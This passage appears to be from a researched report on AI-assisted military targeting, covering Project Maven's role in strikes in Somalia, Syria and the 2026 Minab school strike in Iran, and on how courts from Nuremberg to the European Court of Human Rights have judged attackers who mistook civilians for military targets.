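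Maven could still have raised the number of strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Early in 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia "an area of active hostilities". According to The Nation, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) could then attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously a target also had to pose a threat to the United States. Lower-level commanders could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk to civilians, even if no model had mislabeled anything.

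A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not would help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes the investigation's concession that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". Shabibi claims more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it did. The figures support that claim, but they would also be compatible with a system that made each identification slightly better while the rules around it became looser.

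The death counts have changed over time. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported that Airwars counted at least 71 civilian deaths from all US actions in Somalia since 2007, while AFRICOM acknowledged two. The newer minimum is 104 for just four of those years. Airwars has evidently added cases or changed what it counts, so some of the difference between the two periods may reflect how thoroughly people documented each one.

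### The vehicle at Barisha

Shabibi's one detailed case is from Syria. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

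The model appears to have been right, because there was a vehicle where it reported one. But the commander needed to know who was inside and whether they were a threat, which a vehicle detector cannot determine. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results, so the public doesn't know what other information the commander had.

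Barisha is therefore a poor example of a model relying on a spurious feature. A person may have made a similar mistake, treating a vehicle's presence near a raid as a sign that it was hostile.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, as the American and Israeli war on Iran began, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Earlier tallies were somewhat higher. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a second missile hit that room and that there were three strikes.

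The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Satellite photographs showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's military intelligence service, still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that code to draw up the coordinates without checking it against current images.

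The New York Times (2026) gives one reason the code was so old. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, while Iran's navy had historically been a low priority. When the navy became a main target of the war, the military was left with files that few people had been maintaining.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays what three sources told CNN in July 2026. They said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform appears to have had alerts built into it. Outdated data is easier to detect than a model's use of a shortcut, because every record can carry a date and a program can flag any record older than a chosen limit. A label that a model bases on scenery looks the same as a sound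 one.

President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The Pentagon opened a fact-finding inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the chain of command. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a demand from Congress on 13 July for their release.

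The fullest account of the review comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in it. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays those findings, but its headline goes well beyond them, since the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon itself has published nothing.

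### What the AI system contributed at Minab

Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely, and a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. By September Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

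In October David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed that AI had helped with targeting in the Minab strike and that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). His belief is consistent with Bloomberg's report. A decision-support system can recommend a site, and a person can approve it after a glance or after an hour's work. The published accounts do not establish which happened at Minab.

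To assign the fault, it is more useful to ask what Maven's recommendation was based on. If the system took the DIA code and ranked the building among other naval targets, the error could have occurred without any mistake by an image-recognition model. Just Security suggests that a tool of this kind may have "laundered" the old label by making a decade-old entry look like fresh analysis. An officer who received the recommendation could have mistaken a repeat of the old label for a second opinion.

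The available evidence, from the DIA code to the ignored alerts, supports stale data as the main cause. A vision model may also have processed current pictures and labelled the school as military because it shared a wall with a naval base. The shared wall would then be a spurious feature in the full sense, but no published account reports that a vision model labelled the building. The records that could rule this out, such as Maven's logs for that target, are in an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

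### How lawyers and the UN have judged the strike

Lawyers who have written about Minab mostly agree that the United States broke the duty to verify. An article in Just Security argues that feasibility depends on time, resources and access, and that all three favoured checking. The target was a fixed building, satellites could photograph it freely, and unclassified images already showed a school. The article treats the failure to check as a violation separate from the strike on a civilian object. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), likewise concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

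They disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Relying on a stale database entry falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. The article proposes the lesser charge of dereliction of duty under US military law, which requires only negligence.

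Kumar (2026), of Human Rights Watch, argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that recklessness may be enough for a war crime. Kumar relies on the ICRC's study of customary law and the Galić judgment, but acknowledges that scholars differ and that the US military reads "wilfully" more narrowly. In a joint statement on 2 April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law similarly found that the strike likely violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

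The CNN report on ignored warnings appeared after these analyses and bears directly on the disagreement. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, and an officer who dismisses an alert that a target file is out of date at least knows the file may be wrong. But the reported alerts concerned the age of the intelligence. Nobody has reported an alert that this building was a school, and a prosecutor would have to show how a given officer understood the risk.

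The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, created by the Human Rights Council in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike on the school was a war crime, because it was an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects (report A/HRC/63/61, 14 September 2026). It reached the same finding on a strike that hit a sports complex and a residential area in the town of Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

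Under Article 51, a missile strike that hits its intended coordinates can still be indiscriminate if it was not directed at a specific military objective. In April, Kumar had described one way to reach such a finding, in which a failure to take feasible precautions results in an indiscriminate attack and the remaining issue is whether the attackers were reckless. The same reasoning could apply to a precise weapon aimed using a model's wrong label.

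The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Its finding concerns the attack as a whole and does not assign a share of the blame to Maven.

### Why a shortcut would stay hidden

To trace a strike to a spurious feature, an investigator would need to know that a model had labelled the target, and would need the frame it processed and the exact version of the model. The investigator would then have to establish what the object was and rerun the model with the object removed from the image or placed against a different background. If the model still output "tank" with the vehicle removed, that would be strong evidence that it relied on a spurious feature.

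Outsiders usually can't begin to investigate, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Shabibi could describe its role at Barisha only because Manson's book revealed it seven years later. AFRICOM also stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. Inquiries are rare unless an error is admitted, and without an inquiry nobody looks for the frame.

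Military investigators could learn more, but only if someone kept the evidence. The software may show an analyst a box and a score without storing the image behind them, and contractors may replace the model several times before an inquiry begins. An autonomous weapon destroys its own camera on impact, so the image survives only if the weapon transmitted it first.

An inquiry can also stop at a human error and miss the model's role in it. People misidentify targets without any software, as US forces did at Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, so investigators can nearly always find a human error near the end of the chain of decisions. They may correctly find that an analyst misidentified a vehicle but leave out that the analyst was agreeing with a model whose output was based on trees in the image.

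Shortcuts are hardest to find when they give the right answer. If most tanks in a region park at the edge of woods, a model that responds to woods will often lead a weapon to a real tank. The attack then kills no civilians and draws no complaint, and the commander trusts the model more. Inquiries examine strikes that went wrong, so even a complete set of their reports would miss every case in which an attacker hit a lawful target for a bad reason.

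## How have courts judged attackers who mistook civilians for military targets?

Courts have seldom tried attackers who mistook civilians for military targets. Armies rarely prosecute their own officers for such errors, and the rulings lawyers cite most often come from cases about burned villages, deliberate sniping and the quality of a criminal investigation. Still, judges reason fairly consistently. They work out what the attacker believed and what information the attacker had, then decide whether that belief excuses the attack.

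### Rendulic and the retreat through Finnmark

In June 1944 General Lothar Rendulic took command of a German army in Lapland. Less than three months later Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops fourteen days to leave, a deadline they could not meet. Two of Rendulic's corps fought their way out over some 1,000 kilometres of bad roads, and in October Germany recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. Soviet troops could pursue him overland by two or three routes or come ashore behind him, and he expected them to do so. As his army crossed the Norwegian province of Finnmark, it evacuated the population and destroyed houses, bridges, ports and communication lines. The Soviet pursuit was never as large as he feared.

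After the war, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals, in a case reported in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction may well have been unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and they acquitted him on that charge.

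The judges relied partly on his honesty, but they also asked whether the facts he had could support his conclusion once he had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he had few ways to learn what the Soviet troops intended.

The charge against Rendulic concerned the destruction of property, which the 1907 Hague Regulations allow when the necessities of war urgently require it. He had wrongly predicted what the enemy would do, not mistaken a civilian for a soldier. Later courts extended the ruling to attackers who misidentify people.

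The same judges gave no such protection to commanders who had information and ignored it. Field Marshal Wilhelm List commanded German forces in south-eastern Europe while they killed thousands of people in reprisals, and reports of the killings reached him. The judges held that a commander cannot ordinarily plead ignorance of reports sent to headquarters, and must ask for more information when a report is plainly inadequate. They were ruling on crimes by subordinates in occupied territory, but if the principle also applies to choosing targets, a commander's available information includes whatever headquarters has received, even if the commander never read it.

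### What the Galić trial judges required

A majority of the ICTY trial judges found that Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, ran a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. Although the case was not about mistaken attacks, the judges had to explain when a shooter may treat someone as a combatant, because Galić's lawyers argued that a description of a victim's age, clothing and activity was not enough to prove that the person was a civilian.

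Under paragraph 50 of the 2003 judgment, clothing, activity, age and sex may all help to show whether someone is a civilian. The judges turned the presumption of civilian status into a test that a shooter can apply. Nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and available information, that the person is a combatant. Paragraph 51 applies the same test to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, which nobody may attack when it is not reasonable to believe that someone is using them to contribute effectively to military action.

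In individual sniping incidents, the judges applied this standard by considering what the shooter could have seen. They looked at the distance to the victim and to the front line, any fighting or military facilities nearby, the victim's age, sex, clothing and apparent activity, and whether daylight and a clear line of sight let the shooter see these things. Witnesses can describe these facts about the victim and the scene, and judges can weigh them.

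Paragraph 54 defines the wilful conduct that the crime requires. Following the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, the judges held that wilful conduct includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result may follow without being certain that it will. A person who acts without thinking about the act or its consequences is only negligent. Under this definition, an operator who knows that a system often mislabels farm vehicles, and fires anyway while accepting that the target may be one, is reckless. An operator who never considered that the label could be wrong is at most negligent, even if the omission was foolish.

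Under paragraph 55, the prosecution must show that the attacker knew or should have known that the victim was a civilian. In cases of doubt, it must show that a reasonable person "could not have believed" that the victim was a combatant. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must hold fire, but at trial this presumption of civilian status does not relieve the prosecution of its burden of proof. Suppose a sniper at dusk mistakes a man's long tool for a rifle. The court must acquit the sniper if a reasonable soldier could have believed the same thing, even if another reasonable soldier might have waited.

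Paragraph 55 uses "should have known", the usual language of negligence, although the judges had excluded negligence in paragraph 54. On one reading, an unreasonable belief is enough to convict, even if the attacker was only careless. On another, the prosecution must prove both that the belief was unreasonable and that the attacker was at least reckless. The second reading is better, because the judges' summary of the crime in paragraph 56 again requires that the offender acted wilfully. Under that reading, however, an attacker who formed an honest but unreasonable belief without thinking breaks the rule in paragraph 50 but commits no crime.

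In paragraph 58, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They wrote this test for the rule on excessive harm, which applies once the attacker has established that the target is military, so it does not strictly govern how the attacker identifies the target. It is still useful because it considers how well the attacker used the available information, not only whether the attacker had it.

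### What the appeal left standing

In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2006), the appeal judges upheld in full the trial judges' account of recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, including their view that negligence is not enough for a conviction.

The appeal judges gave paragraphs 50 and 51 less support than it may appear. Galić had complained that both paragraphs were one-sided without saying why, and the judges took him to be objecting to a different point, that a population stays civilian even when some soldiers live among it. They agreed with the trial judges on that point, but added that it matters how many soldiers there are and whether they are on leave. They did not discuss the two sentences on reasonable belief, nor did they examine paragraph 55 when they discussed the mental element. Those passages therefore remain the view of one trial chamber, which nobody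 overturned but the appeal judges did not specifically endorse.

The trial chamber dismissed the counts of attacking civilians only because it convicted Galić of the graver crime of spreading terror, which includes the same conduct. Its analysis was therefore part of the basis for his conviction.

Galić argued on appeal that an indiscriminate attack can never amount to a direct attack on civilians. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that a court may infer from a weapon's indiscriminate character that the attacker was targeting civilians. Earlier decisions had drawn that kind of inference, in one case from the use of a cluster-bomb warhead. A court may also consider, among other factors, how far the attacking force complied, or tried to comply, with the duty to take precautions. An army that fields an unreliable system and skips the checks therefore gives a prosecutor evidence of intent,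 even if no officer admits to targeting civilians.

### The tankers at Kunduz

The fullest judicial record of a mistaken attack concerns events in northern Afghanistan on the night of 3 September 2009. Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the next hours almost minute by minute.

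An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m., and a surveillance aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight. Its video showed many people around them, and the informant reported that no civilians were there. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, the German commander, Colonel Klein, could get a replacement only by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which he did although they were not. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. and sent infrared pictures to the command post. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, and Klein refused. He had the informant asked at least seven times whether civilians were present, and the informant always said no. At 1.49 a.m. the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs.

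Two boys aged 12 and 8, sons of a local farmer named Abdul Hanan, were among the dead. Nobody has established the full toll. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. The German government paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people, as a gesture, without accepting that it owed the money. A note from the Bundestag, the German parliament, records that Klein's belief that no civilians were near the trucks was in hindsight a misjudgment.

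Several German and European bodies then examined the strike, each with a different question before it.

| Body | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Prosecutor General, 2010 | Should Klein and the sergeant who assisted him face charges? | No. Klein believed that only insurgents were present, and the strike was lawful. |
| Parliamentary inquiry, 2011 | Did the strike comply with the mandate, orders and rules of engagement? | Not fully. It should not have been ordered, though Klein's decision was understandable. |
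| Federal Constitutional Court, 2015 | Was the criminal investigation effective? | Yes. The decision to close it was not arbitrary. |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2016 | Does Germany owe the families compensation? | No. German liability law does not cover combat abroad, and Klein broke no duty in any case. |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2021 | Did Germany investigate the deaths effectively? | Yes. There was no violation of the right to life on this point. |

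The prosecutor closed the case on 16 April 2010 in a decision titled *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (the investigation of Colonel Klein and Staff Sergeant W). The relevant war crime under German law required Klein to have been certain that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor found that he had expected no civilian harm. The prosecutor concluded that the elements of ordinary murder were present, but a soldier has a complete defence if the international law of war permitted the attack, so the prosecutor also had to decide whether the attack was lawful.

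On that point the prosecutor relied on circumstances anyone could check. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, the area was a Taliban stronghold, and Klein had received warnings of attacks with vehicles full of explosives. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier. The prosecutor found that Klein could not have done further reconnaissance in the time available and that the law did not require absolute certainty. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the value of destroying the fuel and killing the fighters.

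Hanan's lawyers challenged several of these inferences, arguing that villagers had been outdoors that night because it was Ramadan and that the informant had not been at the sandbank. A German appeal court declined to consider these arguments because the lawyers had not offered suitable evidence for them.

The infrared video is the weakest part of the reasoning. The German government told the European Court that people appeared on it as dots of heat, which was consistent with the informant's account that they were insurgents. The dots were equally consistent with a crowd of villagers. The prosecutor accepted that the pilots could not have told insurgents from villagers, since Taliban fighters dressed like everyone else. The video showed that people were there but not who they were, so Klein's belief rested on the informant and the general circumstances. The seven calls to the informant could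 reveal a change at the sandbank but not that he had been wrong from the start.

The Federal Court of Justice reached a similar view of Klein's conduct in a suit for damages brought by Hanan and a widow with six children. Wedel's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck* translates much of the judgment into English. The claim failed because the judges held that individuals cannot claim compensation directly under international law and that German law on state liability does not extend to combat abroad. The first holding alone would not have stopped the families from suing under German law.

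They also found that Klein had broken no duty. They wrote that a commander must try to exhaust all available means of reconnaissance, but that a court must judge the result from the commander's position before the attack and cannot blame him for what he neither knew nor could have known. They took into account at least 20 minutes of continuous observation by the jets, the informant's seven answers and the pilots' own assessment. They saw no sign in the radio transcript that the pilots had doubted the informant's report, and they thought a warning flight would have let the fighters escape. Neither they nor the prosecutor gave weight to possible breaches of NATO's rules of engagement, which the prosecutor considered stricter than the law of war.

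In *Hanan v. Germany*, the European judges decided only whether Germany had fulfilled its duty, under the right to life, to investigate killings by its forces. People sometimes cite the case as a ruling that the strike was lawful, but the judges did not decide that. They concluded that the investigators had reliably established the facts, including how Klein checked the target. They accepted that the number of dead was never established, because Klein's criminal liability depended on what he believed when he gave the order. An inquiry into a belief needs the material on which the person formed it. Here the authorities had secured radio recordings and thermal images at once, so the investigators could test Klein's account against them.

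### Two American military inquiries

Armed forces that investigate themselves have reasons to be lenient, but their inquiries examine how a false belief forms in more detail than courts do.

In October 2015, also in Kunduz, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed 42 staff and patients. The crew had meant to hit a government building that Taliban fighters had seized. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said that November that the crew's coordinates had led to an open field. The crew therefore looked for a large building that fitted a spoken description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft's system later pointed to the correct building, the crew still relied on the description.

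The inquiry concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people and called the attack a "tragic accident" (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *"Mistakes" in War*). Critics objected that the inquiry would have found a war crime only if someone had intended to hit the hospital, a narrower test than the one in Galić.

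On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing that its driver belonged to the local branch of Islamic State and was carrying explosives. He worked for an American charity. In November 2021, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported that the strike had resulted from execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication failures, but he found no violation of the law of war.

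Confirmation bias is the tendency to take new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the observers had decided that the car was a threat, ordinary errands and the loading of containers looked like preparations for an attack. More hours of watching therefore made them more confident without giving them much more evidence. The finding explains why the belief was honest, but not whether it was reasonable. A careful headquarters can guard against a known bias, for instance by assigning an officer to argue that the target is a civilian. Said recommended a measure of that kind for future strikes.

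### The mental element at the International Criminal Court

Prosecutors may find the standard in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) harder to meet than the one in the Galić judgment. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person knows a circumstance, such as a victim's civilian status, if they are aware that it exists. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

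Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to make civilians the object of the attack, so an honest belief that they were fighters would seem to defeat the charge, however careless the belief. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, since judges will doubt that anyone honestly held an absurd belief. Under the Galić test, an absurd belief is no defense if the attacker was reckless, even if the belief was sincere.

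The two tests may differ most on recklessness. In the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, ICC pre-trial judges concluded in 2009 that Article 30 does not cover a person who merely accepts the risk of a result. Hathaway and Khan describe international case law on this point as not entirely consistent and find that several courts have treated recklessness as enough. Lawyers' disagreement about the school strike in Minab is partly over whether recklessness is enough.

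An officer approves a strike from a target list, knowing that about one in five of its labels has been wrong. The officer accepts the risk, which is recklessness under Galić, but does not know, as Article 30 requires, that this target is civilian. If the officer approves a hundred such strikes, about 20 errors are close to certain, and a prosecutor could argue that civilian deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. A weakness of this argument is that the officer still intends each strike to hit a military target.

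### Does a careful mistake break the law at all?

If an attacker makes every feasible check and reasonably believes that a truck of melons is carrying shells, nobody thinks that destroying it is a crime. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the attacker's state has breached the rule of distinction, and Marko Milanovic and Adil Haque are among the scholars who have debated this. The answer matters to the truck's owner because a state owes reparation only if there was a breach. Otherwise any payment is voluntary, as Germany's payments at Kunduz were.

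The argument that a mistaken attack on civilians need not breach the law starts with the wording of the rule. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and Article 48 requires parties to direct their operations at military objectives. The object of an attack is what the attacker aims at, which depends on what the attacker believes the target to be. The Galić trial judges treated reasonable belief as part of the prohibition itself, in paragraphs 50 and 51, before they reached the mental element of the crime. The Protocol also addresses the risk of error separately, by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If every misidentification breached the law anyway, limiting this duty to feasible steps would not protect any attacker.

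However, a state's responsibility does not normally depend on anyone's guilt, and Article 91 makes each party responsible for all acts of its armed forces. The strongest textual argument comes from Article 85, which makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack. That word would be redundant if attackers could only do so on purpose, so the drafters seem to have assumed that someone could break the rule against attacking civilians without the guilty mind that a crime requires.

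That argument shows only that a careless attack can breach the rule without being a crime, because "wilfully" separates deliberate and reckless attacks from careless ones. It doesn't show whether a reasonable attacker who made every feasible check, and so was not careless, also breaches the rule. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing Likely a Violation of International Humanitarian Law* has the same limit. It concludes that when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, reportedly after taking it for a cruise missile, the attack was probably a violation but not a war crime. If the crew skipped checks it could have made, Iran was in breach whether or not the rule excuses reasonable mistakes.

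The Kunduz judgment supports the "no breach" side less than it appears to. The Federal Court of Justice asked whether Klein had culpably broken an official duty, which is a question of German law. It added that a soldier who for practical reasons cannot foresee or avoid a violation of international law commits no breach of duty. That reasoning makes sense only if a violation can occur without the soldier being at fault.

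For a single strike, the "no breach" view is the more natural reading of the Protocol's text and of Galić, and it gives attackers a rule they can follow at the moment of decision. It is harder to defend when the same mistake recurs, because a mistake that was reasonable the first time may not be reasonable once the state has records of similar ones. Hathaway and Khan studied the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors were far more common than officials acknowledged and often had causes the military could have identified. Before a strike at Baghuz in 2019, a commander in Syria relied on a mistaken confirmation that no civilians were present. A similar confirmation had been wrong at Kunduz ten years earlier. Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals without Khan, argues that prosecuting more individuals will not fix faulty systems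 and that the law should stress the state's duty to correct them.

### Belief that rests on a model's output

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an attacker whose belief about a target came from a trained model. The closest case is the European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment on the shooting down of flight MH17, which involved a launcher that could not recognise civilian aircraft but no trained model. Hathaway and Khan ask in a footnote whether someone who sets up an AI system that kills civilians by mistake must then repair it, but they leave the question open.

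The existing rulings give judges little detailed guidance on targeting models. In every case above, the information came from people, from pictures that people looked at, or from the general situation. A court can ask whether an informant was at the river and whether he had been right before. A model's equivalent of that record would be its error rate in similar terrain, but no judgment states how low that rate must be or who must measure it.

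Courts have also not settled whose knowledge counts. The List ruling covers reports that reach a commander's headquarters. A contractor's test showing that a model labels vehicles by the ground beneath them may never reach headquarters, and no court has decided whether such a test is "available" to the officer who fires.

Judges have also not considered whether an analyst who agrees with a model provides independent evidence or only repeats the model's judgment. The German courts accepted heat images as support for the informant's story, although the images were also consistent with the opposite story. A court that took the same approach to a blurred radar image would count the analyst's agreement with the model's label as confirmation, even if the analyst could not have told a tank from a truck without that label.

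If an attacker identifies a target as a tank for a bad reason but it really is a tank, the case may never reach a criminal court. The trial judges in Galić defined the crime of attacking civilians as one that causes death or serious injury, and they expressly declined to decide whether an attack that harms no civilian could also be a crime.

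## What did the European Court of Human Rights decide about a launcher that could not recognise civilian aircraft?

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The launcher's radar gave an airliner the same label as an enemy warplane. On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, its largest panel of judges, held Russia responsible in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The judgment covers the arguments and reasoning on this attack mainly in paragraphs 442 to 466.

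### What the launcher's radar could recognise

A complete Buk system has eleven vehicles: a command post, a target acquisition radar, three vehicles that load and launch missiles, and six launchers that each carry a radar. The judgment calls a launcher with its own radar a Buk-TELAR. It can fight without the rest of the system, but it is then severely limited in what it can identify.

The Dutch government, which brought the MH17 complaint, told the judges that a Buk-TELAR working alone can positively identify only its own side's military aircraft, which it labels "friend", and that it labels everything else "foe". The law of war distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects, but the launcher gives an enemy bomber and a civilian airliner the same label.

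According to the Dutch account, the label "foe" appears for every enemy military aircraft and every airliner. A crew that sees it therefore knows that the aircraft is not its own, but cannot use the label to distinguish an enemy military aircraft from an airliner.

In the weeks before the attack, the separatists had used shoulder-fired missiles that reach about six kilometres. The airspace below roughly ten kilometres was closed, but commercial flights continued above that height because no weapon known to be in the area could hit them. Those flights were within range of a Buk missile, which reaches 24 kilometres.

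### The Hague court's findings in 2022

A Dutch criminal court had already tried four men, and the European judges relied on its findings of fact. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the missile was launched from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. In their absence, the Dutch court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of causing the crash and of 298 murders, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted Oleg Pulatov, and the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2022) did not appeal.

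The three convicted men had commanded the separatist forces or organised the launcher's transport and protection. The case file did not establish what the launcher's crew did, who ordered the launch or why, so the judges reasoned from how the weapon is operated. A trained crew has to identify a target, check it and then decide whether to fire, so a Buk missile is not launched by accident. The judges concluded that the crew fired on purpose, apparently believing that the aircraft was military, and that this mistake did not remove the intent to kill those on board.

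The error made no difference because the charge was murder under ordinary criminal law, and killing the crew of a Ukrainian military transport would also have been murder. Soldiers in an international armed conflict can claim immunity for lawful acts of war. Russia denied that the separatists belonged to its forces, so the defendants had no immunity and no right to shoot at any aircraft.

Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) argued for murder charges within a month of the attack, on the ground that an honest mistake about the target would defeat a war-crimes charge. Murder charges would seldom work against the soldiers most likely to use a target-recognition model, because they could usually claim the immunity that the separatists lacked.

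### From a mistaken belief to an unlawful attack

The European judges had to decide whether Russia had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 permits lethal force only to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. None of these covers shooting at enemy aircraft. Article 15 lets a state formally suspend Article 2 for deaths from "lawful acts of war", but Russia had not done so. A killing could therefore comply with the law of war and still violate Article 2. To see whether this was such a case, the judges first checked whether the attack complied with the law of war.

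In paragraph 455, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Hague court's finding that the crew fired the missile at MH17 intentionally, most likely mistaking the plane for a military aircraft, and knew that everyone on board would die.

Scholars disagree about whether a mistake about the target always breaches the rule of distinction or whether an honest and reasonable one does not. In paragraph 458, the judges declined to settle this, writing that they would need to do so only if it "could be shown" that an honest and reasonable mistake had occurred. An important consideration was whether those in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce the risk to life. The disputed question therefore does not arise for an attacker who made no attempt to check.

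That condition closely resembles one in a brief that Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah submitted for the University of Nottingham's Human Rights Law Centre (*HRLC intervenes in ECtHR Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*). The brief went further than the judges, arguing that if an attacker took all feasible precautions and the target still turned out to be civilian, there would be no breach of the law of war and should be none of Article 2. The judgment summarises this argument at length, so readers can easily mistake it for the ruling. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, credits the Court with two phrases about mistakes from paragraphs 423 and 424, which summarise the brief. The judgment is not authority for the view that a careful mistake is lawful.

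The brief also drew on *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an honest but mistaken belief can justify the use of force. Errors in planning the operation can still put the state in breach. The Court cited *McCann* in its own statement of principles, adding that judges must examine the planning and control of an operation as well as the conduct of the person who used force. This matters for decisions that depend on software, because the officer who approves a strike may sincerely trust a label that the people who fielded the system had good reason to doubt.

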